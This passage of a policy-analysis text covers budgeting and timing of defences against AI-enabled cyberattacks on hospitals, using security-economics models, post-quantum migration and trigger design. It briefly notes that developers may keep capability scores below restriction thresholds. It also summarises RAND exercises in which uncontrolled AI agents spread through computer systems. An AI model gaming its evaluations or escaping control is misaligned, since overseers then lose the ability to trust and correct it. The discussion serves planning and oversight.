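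One obstacle to a full RDM study is the lack of data to check the model against. Robalino and Lempert could require every simulated future to reproduce fifty years of economic history, and water planners have long records of river flow. Nobody has a comparable record linking AI capability to successful attacks on hospitals. Detailed models are also expensive, so many organisations cannot afford RDM.

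A government agency could still start with a model as small as the patching example. It would need to ask hospitals how long they take to install critical patches and collect reports of how soon after disclosure attackers use each flaw. With those figures, it could tell each hospital how fast attackers would have to improve before its patching plan failed.

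## Setting the size of the defensive budget

So far the security chief has compared spending nothing, $3 million on hardening or $10 million on the emergency programme. A board can usually approve any amount in between. Under the standard economic model of security spending, if the board's advisers disagree ninefold about the expected damage, their budgets differ by much less than ninefold.

### The Gordon–Loeb model

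Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should spend to protect a set of information. Their model needs the probability p of an attack, the probability v that an attack succeeds against the present defences, and the loss L if it does. Without new spending, the expected loss is p × v × L. Spending an amount z lowers the chance of success from v to S(z, v), so the net benefit is:

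net benefit = (v − S(z, v)) × p × L − z

The model assumes that each extra dollar lowers the chance that an attack succeeds by less than the dollar before it, because a sensible firm buys the most effective measures first. The firm should keep spending until the next dollar would reduce expected loss by only one dollar.

Gordon and Loeb studied two families of curves for S, v/(az + 1)^b and v^(az + 1), where a and b describe how effectively spending reduces risk. For both families, the best amount to spend is always less than 1/e (about 37%) of the expected loss. Mathematicians later proved that this limit holds for any curve on which each dollar removes the same percentage of the remaining risk as the dollar before it, or a smaller one.

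*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a practical guide to the model, applies it $1 million at a time. In its example, a hypothetical manufacturer estimates how likely a breach of each of its databases is and how much it would cost, then keeps adding $1 million to a database's protection as long as each addition cuts the expected loss by more than $1 million. The results show that a more exposed system doesn't always warrant a bigger budget. A database worth $100 million with a 60% chance of a breach gets $4 million, but one with an 80% chance gets only $3 million. This is because the guide assumes that spending reduces risk fastest where defences are weakest, so the first $3 million removes nearly all the risk to the more exposed database.

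The guide concedes that there is no sure way to find out how much each million spent will achieve. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson sees no reason to assume that any curve in the two families describes a real defence. The model is most useful for showing how changes in its inputs affect the best budget.

### A ninefold dispute

Suppose the advisers agree on what fraction of the expected loss a given amount of spending would prevent, but disagree on how large that loss is. Let X be the expected loss without new spending, in millions of dollars, and let X/(z + 1) be the expected loss after the group spends z million. The total cost is then X/(z + 1) + z. It is lowest when the next dollar spent reduces the expected loss by a dollar, which happens when X/(z + 1)² = 1, so the best z is √X − 1. If X is below 1, the group should spend nothing.

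| Expected loss without new spending | Best spending | Total cost with the best spending | Total cost if the group spends 3 | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| 16 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 36 | 5 | 11 | 12 | 1 |

The advisers disagree by a factor of nine, but spending $3 million never costs more than $1 million above the best choice. That is also true for every value of X between 4 and 36, because the extra cost of spending z is:

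extra cost = (√X − (z + 1))² / (z + 1)

Only the square root of X matters here, so a disputed range of 4 to 36 narrows to 2 to 6. Spending slightly too much or too little also adds little to the total cost, because near the best amount the last dollars save almost exactly what they cost.

Following only one adviser is riskier. If the group spends $1 million and X is really 36, it pays $8 million more than it needed to. If it spends $5 million and X is really 4, it pays $2.7 million more. Spending too little is therefore the worse mistake. Minimax regret gives a budget of $3 million.

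Fielder, König and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty in Cyber Security Investments*, found something similar with a more detailed model. They had a program choose among ten security measures under a fixed budget, adding varying amounts of random error to the estimates of how well each measure worked. The errors often changed which measures the program chose, but except at the smallest budget, they moved the average expected damage by no more than 2 points on a 100-point scale. The estimates were as likely to be too high as too low, so the result is less reassuring if a vendor exaggerates what its product can do.

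The example above is also favorable to the group in two ways. First, a wider dispute would cost more. If X could be anywhere from 4 to 400, the safest compromise would be to spend $10 million, which could cost $7.4 million more than the best choice. Second, the curve assumes that the first $3 million removes three-quarters of the expected loss, while hardening removed only 50% to 58% for that price in the hospital group's earlier cost table.

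The curve X/(z/3 + 1) fits that table better. It removes 50% of the loss for $3 million and 77% for $10 million. The emergency programme, which also cost $10 million, removed 75% to 85%. The best spending is now √(3X) − 3, which is $0.5 million, $3 million and $8 million for the table's expected losses of $4 million, $12 million and $40 million. Spending $3 million could now cost $4.1 million more than the best choice, while spending $4.2 million could cost at most $1.9 million more. The best amounts differ more when each dollar achieves less, so the chief should work as hard on estimating what the measures achieve as on estimating the danger.

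The 37% limit is easy to misuse in such a dispute. In the table above, 37% of the expected loss is $1.5 million if X is 4 and $13.2 million if X is 36, so advisers who disagree about X also disagree about the limit. The limit is also a ceiling rather than a target. If X is 36, spending the full $13.2 million would leave the group $4.8 million worse off overall than spending the recommended $5 million.

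### When the middle amount is a bad choice

#### Attackers who respond

Gordon and Loeb treat the chance of an attack as fixed, like the chance of a storm. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022) adds an attacker who can see how strong the defences are. If each attempt succeeds with probability s, the probability that at least one of y attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − s)^y. The attacker chooses the y that maximizes expected profit.

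Suppose a success is worth $100,000 to the attacker and each attempt costs $10,000. If each attempt has an 80% chance of success, the attacker makes about 1.7 attempts and succeeds 94% of the time. (The calculation allows fractions of an attempt.) If the defender cuts the chance to 24%, the attacker makes 3.7 attempts and still succeeds 63% of the time. Below 9.5%, attacking is no longer profitable, so the attacker makes no attempts.

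The defender therefore gains little from a partial defence and a great deal from one that is just strong enough to deter an attack. In one of Ebel and Mitra's examples, the defender should either spend just enough to deter an attack, if its initial chance of being breached is below about 80%, or spend nothing. They find that budgets set with the one-sided model are often too low, and that the best budget can approach the whole potential loss.

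This matters to the Mythos dispute because an AI model that builds exploits would make attempts cheaper. If the cost of an attempt fell from $10,000 to $5,000, the defender would have to reduce the chance of success to below 4.9%, instead of 9.5%, to deter the same attacker. But this calculation assumes only one attacker and one target. A criminal who attacks thousands of organisations automatically may not study any of them, and a hostile government may not care about profit. Deterrence is a better argument for a large budget when attackers carefully choose a few valuable victims.

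#### Attacks that come in clusters

Attacks often come in bursts after criminals learn of a new flaw. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) simulates an organisation that faces about 60 attacks a year. Each attack raises the rate of further attacks, and half of that increase fades within about 17 days. The simulated defences also lose a fifth of their value each year as they go out of date.

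For an organisation that started with weak defences, the best flexible policy produced up to 15% more net benefit than the best constant rate of spending. The gain came mainly from spending early, while defences were still weak, and hardly any came from reacting to attacks. A schedule fixed in advance, which ignored the clustering of attacks but used the right average rate, came within 0.6% of the best policy. Underestimating the average rate by more than half, however, reduced net benefit by about 8% to 11%.

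These results probably understate the harm from clusters of attacks because the model includes only average losses. A hospital still restoring its records from one attack could suffer much more than usual from a second.

#### Losses that fall on other people

When a hospital's systems fail, patients and neighbouring hospitals suffer too. Suppose X is 16 for the hospital group and another 20 for everyone else. On the first curve, the group would spend $3 million if it counted only its own losses and $5 million if it counted everyone's. The extra $2 million would save other people $1.7 million but leave the group $0.7 million worse off, so its board has a financial reason to refuse to spend it.

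The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warned that such losses can lead rational private firms to spend too little on security. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (Bank of Canada, 2024) reaches the same conclusion for firms whose clients can't see how much they spend. It suggests that a regulator set a minimum level of investment or make firms bear more of their clients' losses. A government agency therefore should not judge how much defence is worthwhile by what hospitals choose to spend.

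#### Defences that work only when complete

Willemson found that the 37% limit fails for a threat that enough money can remove entirely. If every dollar removes $1.01 of expected loss until none is left, the firm should spend almost as much as the expected loss. Willemson also built a curve that meets Gordon and Loeb's stricter conditions but for which the best spending still comes close to 50% of the expected loss.

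Compromise is worst for a measure that achieves nothing until it is finished. Suppose separating the hospital group's networks costs $6 million and would remove the whole expected loss of $X million, but an attacker can use any connection left open. The group should spend $6 million if X is above 6 and nothing if it is below. Spending $3 million would waste the money whatever the value of X, and if X were 36, it would leave the group $33 million worse off than spending the full $6 million. The advisers should settle whether X is above or below 6 instead of agreeing on an amount in between.

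A strong measure can be a poor choice if buying it leaves too little money to protect another route. *Dealing with uncertainty in cybersecurity decision support* (Zhang and Malacaria, 2025) gives an example in which a defender can afford two of four measures. The most effective one cuts an attacker's chance of success at one step to a tenth, but it isn't in the best pair because buying it would leave another route unprotected.

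### Spending when the estimates themselves are unreliable

The chief may not trust any of these numbers. *Allocating Security Expenditures under Knightian Uncertainty* (Ben-Gad, Ben-Haim and Peled, 2007) applies info-gap theory to a government in that position. The government has best estimates of the chance of war over a decade and of the damage, but both could be badly wrong. It can buy large traditional forces, or smaller high-technology forces that depend on intelligence and precision weapons. The smaller forces do better in most wars but are more likely to fail catastrophically against a massive invasion.

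For each amount of error, the study finds the level of spending with the best worst-case result. An error of 100% means the chance of war, or of any given level of damage, could be up to twice the estimate. The table shows this spending as a share of national income (GDP), assuming a war could destroy at most half of GDP.

| Error the plan must withstand | Total spending | Traditional forces | High-technology forces |
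|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5% | 0% | 1.5% |
| 100% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 5.1% |
| 200% | 18.6% | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| 300% | 26.3% | 18.8% | 7.5% |

The totals are a poor guide to how much anyone should spend. Ben-Gad and colleagues invented the curves that link spending to damage. The total also rises more than seventeenfold depending on how much error the government wants to withstand. The theory doesn't determine how much error that should be, so a frightened board could use it to justify almost any budget.

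The change in the mix of spending is more useful. As the government trusts its estimates less, the share spent on traditional forces grows from zero to more than two-thirds, because those forces limit the worst damage. That result also depends on the invented curves, but the reasoning applies wherever one measure does better on average and another does better in a disaster.

Suppose the hospital group can buy a monitoring tool that stops half of all serious attacks, or backups that cut the damage from each attack from $40 million to $20 million. Both halve the expected loss, so they rank equally in the Gordon–Loeb model. If the group could survive a loss of $20 million but not one of $40 million, it should buy the backups. They would also help against an attack nobody had thought of, which the tool might miss.

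Zhang and Malacaria tested another way to choose a mix of measures when nobody knows how well each one works. For each mix, they calculate the risk that would remain in each of many scenarios and multiply those risks together, then choose the mix with the smallest product. Halving the risk in any scenario halves the product, so no single bad scenario determines the choice. In their simulations, this rule produced a lower average risk than minimax regret. Minimax regret gives a better guarantee about the worst scenario, so it suits an organisation that could not recover from a disaster.

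### Dividing the budget

The chief can now divide the budget into a base, a part that depends on the disputed claim, and a reserve. The figures below use the second curve and cover the same 20 months as the earlier cost table.

The base pays for what the group would need if the trend continued and Anthropic had never announced Mythos Preview. The expected loss is then $12 million, and the best amount to spend is $3 million, which is also the price of the hardening package. Critics of Anthropic have no reason to object to this part, though they could still question the attack rate behind it. If the chief thought attackers were as likely to gain little from AI as to follow the trend, the average expected loss would fall to $8 million and the base to $1.9 million.

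The second part depends on the chance that the claim was true and the ability spreads fast. If both are true, the expected loss would rise to $40 million. Since the remaining loss is always proportional to X, the chief can put the average of the two losses into the formula. The table gives the results in millions of dollars.

| Chance that the claim was true and the ability spreads fast | Average expected loss | Best total spending | Part that depends on the claim |
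|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 10% | 14.8 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 17.6 | 4.3 | 1.3 |
| 45% | 24.6 | 5.6 | 2.6 |
| 100% | 40 | 8.0 | 5.0 |

An adviser who puts the chance at 10% would spend $3.7 million in total, and one who puts it at 45% would spend $5.6 million, so their disagreement amounts to $1.9 million. A chief who settles on 20% would spend $4.3 million, almost the same as the $4.2 million compromise found earlier without probabilities. In each of the three states, the $4.3 million budget costs at most $2 million more than the best choice.

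This second part should grow or shrink with the grade of the evidence, and it should pay for measures that address the best-supported part of the claim, which for Mythos Preview was exploit building. The chief might therefore start by isolating machines that nobody can patch, since an exploit for a known flaw would work on them for years. The group should not scale down a measure that works only when complete. If the money covers a third of a network separation, the group should fully separate two of its six hospitals or spend the money on something else.

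The reserve covers the difference between what the group spends now and what it would need if the claim proved true, or $8.0 million − $4.3 million = $3.7 million. It lets the group spend more if it has underestimated the attack rate, which was the expensive mistake in Callegaro and colleagues' simulations. Reacting to each burst of attacks gained little in those simulations and would not justify a reserve of this size. The reserve is useful only for measures that work soon after the group pays for them, so the early replacement of medical devices has to compete for money from the other two parts of the budget.

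Someone also has to be able to spend the reserve. The University of Maryland's *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026) describes a paper in which Gordon, Loeb and Lei Zhou apply the model to AI-driven attacks. They recommend updating estimates of the chance of attack, the possible loss and the effect of spending as evidence arrives. They also note that a finance chief often controls the money while the security chief is responsible for the results. If the two have not agreed on the conditions for releasing the reserve, they may respond to new evidence only by arguing about the budget again.

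### Anthropic's own spending

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in model credits and $4 million in donations through Project Glasswing. The credits depend on the disputed claim, because they are worth much less if cheaper models find the same flaws. The donations resemble a base, since maintainers can use the money to fix flaws whichever model found them. About 96% of the total therefore depends on the claim, compared with 30% of the hospital group's $4.3 million.

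Some of that difference is reasonable. Anthropic had much better evidence about its model than any hospital did, and it provides credits by supplying computing time rather than paying their full price in cash. Credits also introduce customers to its product, so the company had a commercial reason to prefer them.

The curl project's experience with Anthropic's scanning service suggests that the donations were too small a share of the total. More credits would produce more reports like the ones curl received, most of which were not vulnerabilities. Maintainers would still need time to check the reports and fix the flaws.

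## Deciding what to start now and what to hold for a trigger

The hospital group's security chief also has to decide when to begin each measure, since even a well-funded one can come too late. The advisers disagree about when the threat will arrive, but they don't have to settle this for every measure. Some measures take so long that the group should start them now even if the threat arrives as late as any adviser expects. Others are quick enough that the group can wait even if it arrives as early as any adviser expects.

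### The lead-time rule

The group should start a measure early enough to finish it by the date it expects the threat to arrive. If new backups take five months to install and the threat is a year away, the group can wait at most seven months.

Suppose the group's defences will stop being adequate when AI models can handle hacking tasks eight times as long as they can now, which is three doublings away. With a doubling time of 8 months, AISI's estimate of November 2025, the threat arrives in 24 months. With the February estimate of 4.7 months, it arrives in 14. An adviser who accepts the February estimate but also thinks Mythos Preview is 7 months ahead of the trend expects it in 7. The general formula is:

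latest start = n × d − a − lead time

Here n is the number of doublings left, d is the doubling time and a is how many months ahead the newest model is. The table applies the formula to four measures with invented lead times.

| Measure | Lead time | Latest start if the threat is 24 months away | 14 months away | 7 months away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing unsupported medical devices | 30 months | 6 months ago | 16 months ago | 23 months ago |
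| Separating the hospitals' networks | 12 months | In 12 months | In 2 months | 5 months ago |
| Patching within 7 days | 4 months | In 20 months | In 10 months | In 3 months |
| Round-the-clock monitoring by a contractor | 2 months | In 22 months | In 12 months | In 5 months |

Under every view in the dispute, measures with lead times over 24 months should start now, and those with lead times under 7 months can wait. The dispute affects timing only for measures with lead times from 7 to 24 months, such as separating the networks.

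The formula gives the latest sensible date, which isn't always the best one. Faster patching also stops ordinary attacks, so the group gains nothing by holding it back for three months. A measure with a long lead time may also not be worth its price. The chief can deal with the medical devices in stages, starting with nine months of surveying them and negotiating with manufacturers. This first stage costs little and shortens the wait if the group later decides to buy. Cutting the old devices off from the rest of the network protects them in the meantime.

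The three doublings is the least well-supported number here. AISI cautions that its data do not show when AI will reach any particular level of capability, let alone the level at which one hospital's defences fail. If the number is two, the threat arrives in 16, 9 or 2 months, and the patching programme is already late on the fastest view. If it is five, the threat is at least 16 months away on every view, and separating the networks can wait.

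In August 2026, more than 100 companies signed an open letter warning that hospitals and other organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Several signatories sell AI or security products, so the letter is weak evidence for the shortest estimate. But the chief can't rule it out, and planning the network separation now would waste little if the estimate proved wrong.

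### How long secrets have to last

Encryption needs an earlier start than most defences, because an attacker can record encrypted data today and decrypt it years later. The mathematician Michele Mosca expressed the problem as an inequality. An organisation is already late if:

x + y > z

Here x is the number of years the data must stay secret, y is the number of years the organisation needs to move to new encryption, and z is the number of years until someone can break the old encryption. We add x and y because the organisation keeps sending data under the old encryption until the move is complete, and the last of that data must stay secret for another x years.

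The value of x varies widely. In SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), the computer scientist Steven Bellovin notes that the NSA wants to keep some secrets for 75 years or more, while hardly anyone will care about his Amazon purchases by then. For digital signatures, which prove who sent a message, x is often close to zero, because someone who learns to forge signatures in 2040 cannot use that skill to log in to a hospital's systems in 2027.

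Suppose the hospital group needs four years to replace its old encryption, and its advisers disagree about whether that encryption will last another 10 years or another 20. Patient records that must stay secret for 20 years fail the test on both estimates, since 20 + 4 is more than 20. Appointment reminders that matter for one year pass on both. The disagreement affects only data that must stay secret for between 6 and 16 years.

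Moving still helps even if the group fails the test. If the old encryption lasts 20 years, every patient record the group sends before it finishes moving could be readable too early. Finishing in two years instead of four would halve the number of exposed records.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

In early December 2026, organisations had to make this calculation while the most important evidence was secret. On 2 December, the NSA and two other US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in current use. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA nevertheless told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers that could break much of today's encryption if someone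 builds one large enough.

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said that the weaknesses did not affect the new post-quantum standards, and that they would not publish their methods or exactly when they had made the discoveries. Neither the companies nor the government identified the affected standards. Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that they also did not disclose whether the weaknesses broke those standards completely or only weakened them.

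Outsiders could check more of Anthropic's earlier work. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and found a better attack on a reduced version of the common cipher AES. The cryptographer Matthew Green wrote in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the HAWK attack was easy to verify, because it ran in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme and anyone with the code could see whether it recovered the keys. The AES result was a subtler speed-up. Computer-checked proofs can help with such results, but an expert still has to confirm that the proved theorem is the right one.

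In December, outsiders had only hints to go on. The NSA had told operators to look for several cryptographic methods, including most elliptic curves, which protect much of the web. Schneier (2026) inferred in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* that someone had found a weakness in elliptic curves, though almost certainly not one that exposed working systems. Bellovin drew a similar conclusion on SMBlog. But Matishak and Martin note that none of the listed methods was approved for national security systems anyway, so the list is weaker evidence than it looks.

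Companies' actions are better evidence. Johnson (2026), in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*, reports that from 15 March 2027 Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting one widely used elliptic-curve method in the keys of the companies that vouch for websites. Visitors to affected sites will see a full-page warning. Google gave no reason, but it probably wouldn't disrupt websites over an empty rumour. Anthropic and OpenAI also brought forward the deadline for replacing their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027. They could gain publicity by exaggerating the danger, but they would also have to pay for the hurried work.

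The hospital group can decide most of this without knowing how serious the December findings are. Its patient records already failed Mosca's test on both advisers' views, so it should start moving them now. The findings would matter for data in the disputed range. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, likewise advised organisations to speed up but to put high-risk and critical systems first. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) quotes Richard Horne, the head of Britain's cyber agency, recommending "a measured approach" for most users.

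The group can start with inexpensive steps, such as listing where it uses encryption, asking suppliers for their plans and no longer buying equipment whose encryption nobody can replace. It also has to check its websites' certificates before Chrome's deadline, whatever anyone thinks of the research.

Schneier objected to hurrying because the post-quantum methods are newer, so researchers have studied them less and AI may find more flaws in them. NIST's record gives this some support, since every round of its evaluation removed at least one candidate because of newly found flaws. A hybrid system reduces the risk by using an old method and a new one together, so an attacker has to break both. Being able to swap methods easily is also worth paying for, because it helps no matter which method fails next.

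#### Whether to slow the research

Shafi Goldwasser, who won a Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, responded to the alarm with *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She supports withholding dangerous details while defenders prepare, but argues that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a stake in confidence in the field.

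The lead-time rule supports much of this argument. Schneier reported that OpenAI was telling its researchers to stop such work, and he expected the pause to help for only a few months, until open models caught up. A few extra months are little help to an organisation that needs four years to change its encryption, and a pause could also delay the warning that prompts it to start. A pause is more useful when defenders are within months of finishing.

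Secrecy also has drawbacks. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that people panic when they lack solid information, and that major upgrades made in a panic are expensive. Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak. They could then tell hospitals how urgent the change is without publishing a method of attack.

### What settling the dispute is worth

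Holding a measure for a trigger means waiting for information, and the chief can calculate the most that information could be worth. Take the hospital group's cost table from the comparison of decision rules, and suppose the chief gives a probability of 0.3 to an overstated claim, 0.5 to a continued trend and 0.2 to fast spread. Hardening is then the cheapest option, with an expected cost of $9.7 million:

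0.3 × 5 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.2 × 21 = 9.7

If the chief could learn the true state before choosing, the group would carry on as it is in the first state, buy hardening in the second and buy the emergency programme in the third. Its expected cost would be:

0.3 × 4 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.2 × 16 = 8.4

Settling the dispute completely is therefore worth at most $1.3 million to the group. About $1 million of that comes from discovering fast spread in time, and only $0.3 million from discovering that the claim was overstated. The chief should look for evidence of fast spread rather than join the argument about Anthropic's marketing.

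A perfect answer also loses its value if the group delays hardening too long to get it. With these probabilities, hardening prevents $8.5 million of expected damage over the 20 months, or about $0.43 million a month. Waiting four months would therefore add $1.7 million in expected damage, which is more than the answer is worth. The group should harden now and use any later evidence to decide whether to do more.

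Real tests are imperfect. Suppose a test would detect fast spread 80% of the time and raise a false alarm 10% of the time. The group would buy the emergency programme after a positive result, and the test would be worth about $0.37 million. If the false-alarm rate were 30%, the chance of fast spread after a positive result would be 40%, below the level of about 52% at which the emergency programme becomes cheaper. The test would then be worth nothing, because the group would buy hardening whatever the result.

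A government should value the same test more than a single hospital group would, because every hospital can use one published result. If the better test cost $5 million, no single group would pay for it, but it would be worth the cost once 14 similar groups could use the result. This is a strong argument for public testing bodies such as AISI. Governments lose much of this benefit when they keep results secret. After the NSA's announcement, for example, hospitals could follow its advice but could not work out whether their own systems were among the urgent cases.

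### Adaptive pathways

The group doesn't have to choose its whole programme at once. In 2013, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues, who worked on water management in the Netherlands, developed a method for planning a sequence of actions whose timing depends on events. Planners first work out the conditions under which each action would stop being good enough, and estimate when those conditions would arrive in different futures. They then map the actions that could follow, choose a first step that keeps good later options open, and decide what to monitor.

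London's Thames Estuary 2100 plan is the best-known example. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates, has protected the city from storm surges since the early 1980s, but rising seas will eventually make it inadequate. When the Environment Agency published the plan in 2012, scientists could not say whether the sea would rise by less than a metre or by more than two before 2100. The agency planned for this range without settling on one forecast. It would maintain and improve the existing defences first, then choose around 2050 between upgrading the barrier and building a new one, with the work complete by 2070. It also reserved land that later defences might need.

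The agency monitors ten indicators, including sea level, the condition of the walls and how often the barrier closes. After its first full review, it brought the decision on the barrier forward to 2040. A plan with a single fixed design would have been much harder to adjust.

Sea level is easier to monitor than AI capability, though. It rises by millimetres a year, and tide gauges have measured it for more than a century. The hospital group may get only months of warning, so it should hold reviews monthly or quarterly, and it needs more measures that it can start quickly.

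The group's first step is the hardening package, which includes patching within 7 days. In the earlier patching model, that plan fails against an attacker with the best models after about 10 months if capability doubles every 4.7 months, and after about 17 months if it doubles every 8. The group could next patch internet-facing systems within 3 days, then add round-the-clock monitoring.

Paying to keep a step available can be worthwhile. Suppose the contractor charges $100,000 a month for monitoring, which would save the group $300,000 a month under fast spread but only $40,000 otherwise. With a 20% chance of fast spread, the expected saving is $92,000 a month, less than the fee, so the group shouldn't buy monitoring yet. But the contractor normally needs two months to start. A retainer that let monitoring begin at once would gain the group $400,000 if fast spread occurred, so it is worth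 up to $80,000, provided the group notices fast spread when it begins.

### Designing a trigger

A trigger is a measurement result, agreed beforehand, that starts a prepared action. "We will act if AI gets much more dangerous" is too vague to be a trigger, because the advisers would repeat their old argument about whether it had happened.

The chief should choose a measurement close to the harm. For deciding when to patch faster, a good measurement is the typical number of days between the disclosure of a flaw in software the group uses and the first attack that exploits it. A time horizon on a benchmark gives earlier warning, but nobody knows how to use it to estimate the number of attacks on hospitals.

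The trigger has to come early enough for the action to work. Suppose the group needs four months to move from 7-day to 3-day patching, and another month to collect the figures and get the board's approval. In the patching model, attackers' time halves with each doubling, so the trigger should be:

7 days × 2^(5/4.7) ≈ 15 days

With a doubling time of 8 months, a trigger of about 11 days would be enough. The chief should use 15, since starting a little early has only a small downside. A 15-day trigger still doesn't protect against another sudden jump of 7 months. Allowing for one would raise the trigger to 41 days, and attackers in the model already need only 30. A chief who takes such a jump seriously should start immediately.

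#### False alarms and misses

A more sensitive trigger misses fewer threats and raises more false alarms. The right balance depends on what each mistake costs:

break-even chance = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The group should start the contractor's monitoring once the chance of fast spread passes about 23%, because a false alarm wastes $60,000 a month and a miss loses $200,000. For the emergency programme, the threshold is about 52%, because the two mistakes cost about the same. If the group used one threshold for every measure, it would start monitoring too late or replace its medical devices too soon.

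Using two measurements can reduce either missed threats or false alarms, depending on how the group combines them. Suppose each measurement misses a real threat 20% of the time and raises a false alarm 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. If either one is enough to start the action, the group misses only 4% of threats but has false alarms 19% of the time. If the group requires both, it has false alarms only 1% of the time but misses 36% of threats. Requiring only one suits cheap, reversible measures, and requiring both suits expensive ones. These figures won't hold if both measurements come from the same tests, because their errors won't be independent.

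#### Measurements that stop working

A trigger can never go off if it is set higher than the test can measure. The longest task in the hacking suite that AISI uses to estimate time horizons takes an expert 12 hours, so a model could pass a 40-hour trigger without anyone being able to tell. The people who write a trigger should therefore agree on what happens when a model reaches the limit of the test. The safest rule is to treat the trigger as reached until someone supplies a harder test.

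A government that tests only when a developer announces a new model could miss a change like the one between the two checkpoints of Mythos Preview.

People may also manipulate the measurement. A developer may keep a score below the level that triggers restrictions, and a contractor may sound an alarm because it gets paid when one sounds. The hospital group should use figures from a body with no stake in the result, such as a national cyber agency, and name someone on its own staff to check them on a fixed day each month. If the figures don't appear, that person should tell the board, because the threat may still be there.

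Temporary measures also need a second trigger that ends them, which NHS England's closure of its code lacked.

### What has to be ready beforehand

A trigger is useful only if someone has already prepared the action it calls for. RAND's crisis exercises give some idea of what governments would lack. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario in which experts played senior US officials advising the president. In the first turn, the players faced a massive cyberattack that the government could not trace. In the second, set about a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused the attack and were spreading through computer systems around the world.

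The players favoured very different and incompatible actions depending on whether they blamed China, a terrorist group or an AI for the attack. They wanted to identify the attacker quickly, but much of the necessary expertise was in private AI companies, and much of the information belonged to the owners of the affected networks. A government that waits for a crisis to arrange access to both would have to negotiate it while the attack continued.

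They also wanted backup systems for critical infrastructure, secure communications that would still work, and a detailed plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the AI agents had spread as far as they had in the scenario. Four games with an extreme, invented attack can't show how likely such a crisis is or whether these preparations would work. The games are better evidence about lead times, because they show which things experienced people tried to use and did not have.

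The hospital group has an easier task than the players did, because its first steps (disconnecting a ward, switching to paper records and restoring backups) don't depend on who is attacking. But someone has to sign the monitoring retainer, print the paper forms and arrange a way to phone staff when the network is down, all beforehand. The chief should also rehearse the trigger by announcing one morning that the figure has reached 15 days and timing how long the group takes to approve the money. If approval takes three months instead of the one month assumed, the trigger has to move from 15 days to about 20.

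## Deciding on safeguards when a dangerous ability cannot be ruled out

The hospital group has to protect itself against models that other people built. An AI developer has to decide what to do about its own model before releasing it, or a regulator may decide instead. Either can block dangerous requests, limit who uses the model, guard it against theft or delay the release. The developer and regulator know far more about the model than a hospital does, but their tests may not show whether it has a dangerous ability.

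### Ruling an ability in or out

A developer can wait to add a safeguard until tests show that the model has a dangerous ability (ruling it in), or add the safeguard unless tests show that the model lacks the ability (ruling it out). Both policies lead to the same decision when the tests are clear. When the tests are ambiguous, only the second leads the developer to add the safeguard.

Which approach is better depends on what the safeguard costs and what it would prevent. Let p be the probability that the model has the ability, L the harm to expect if it does and nobody adds the safeguard, e the share of that harm the safeguard prevents, and C the safeguard's cost. The developer pays C whether or not the model is dangerous, and the safeguard prevents p × e × L of harm on average. It is therefore worth having when:

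p > C / (e × L)

If C is 1, e is 0.5 and L is 100, the break-even probability is 2%. The developer should keep the safeguard until the chance that the model has the ability falls below 2%. A 5% chance is therefore enough to justify the safeguard, even though most people would call the ability unlikely.

L is an average. For example, if the ability would raise by one percentage point the yearly chance of a disaster costing 10,000, L is 100 a year, so C must also be a yearly cost. The table shows how the break-even probability changes with the circumstances.

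| Circumstances | C | e | L | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 1 | 0.5 | 100 | 2% |
| The safeguard also blocks a lot of legitimate work | 10 | 0.5 | 100 | 20% |
| Most attackers can switch to an open-weight model | 1 | 0.05 | 100 | 20% |
| The ability would do ten times as much harm | 1 | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0.2% |

One test is rarely enough to decide whether a safeguard is needed. Suppose the developer starts with a 10% chance that the model has the ability, and runs a test that detects the ability in 80% of models that have it and wrongly reports it in 10% of models that don't. A positive result raises the chance to 47%, so a developer that acts only when the ability is more likely than not would still do nothing. A negative result lowers it to 2.4%, so a developer with a 2% break-even point would still keep the safeguard. A second negative result would lower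 the chance to about 0.5%, but only if the second test isn't prone to missing the ability for the same reasons as the first.

Estimates of harm need to be graded like any other claim, because the formula is easy to abuse with a very large L. If someone sets the harm at a million, any chance above 0.0002% justifies the safeguard, and no test could establish a probability that low.

### What developers have done

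According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI developers, some developers specify in advance which abilities would be too dangerous without sufficient safeguards. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical backgrounds make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A developer can test for this ability by asking novices to simulate the main steps, some with the model and some without, and comparing how often each group succeeds.

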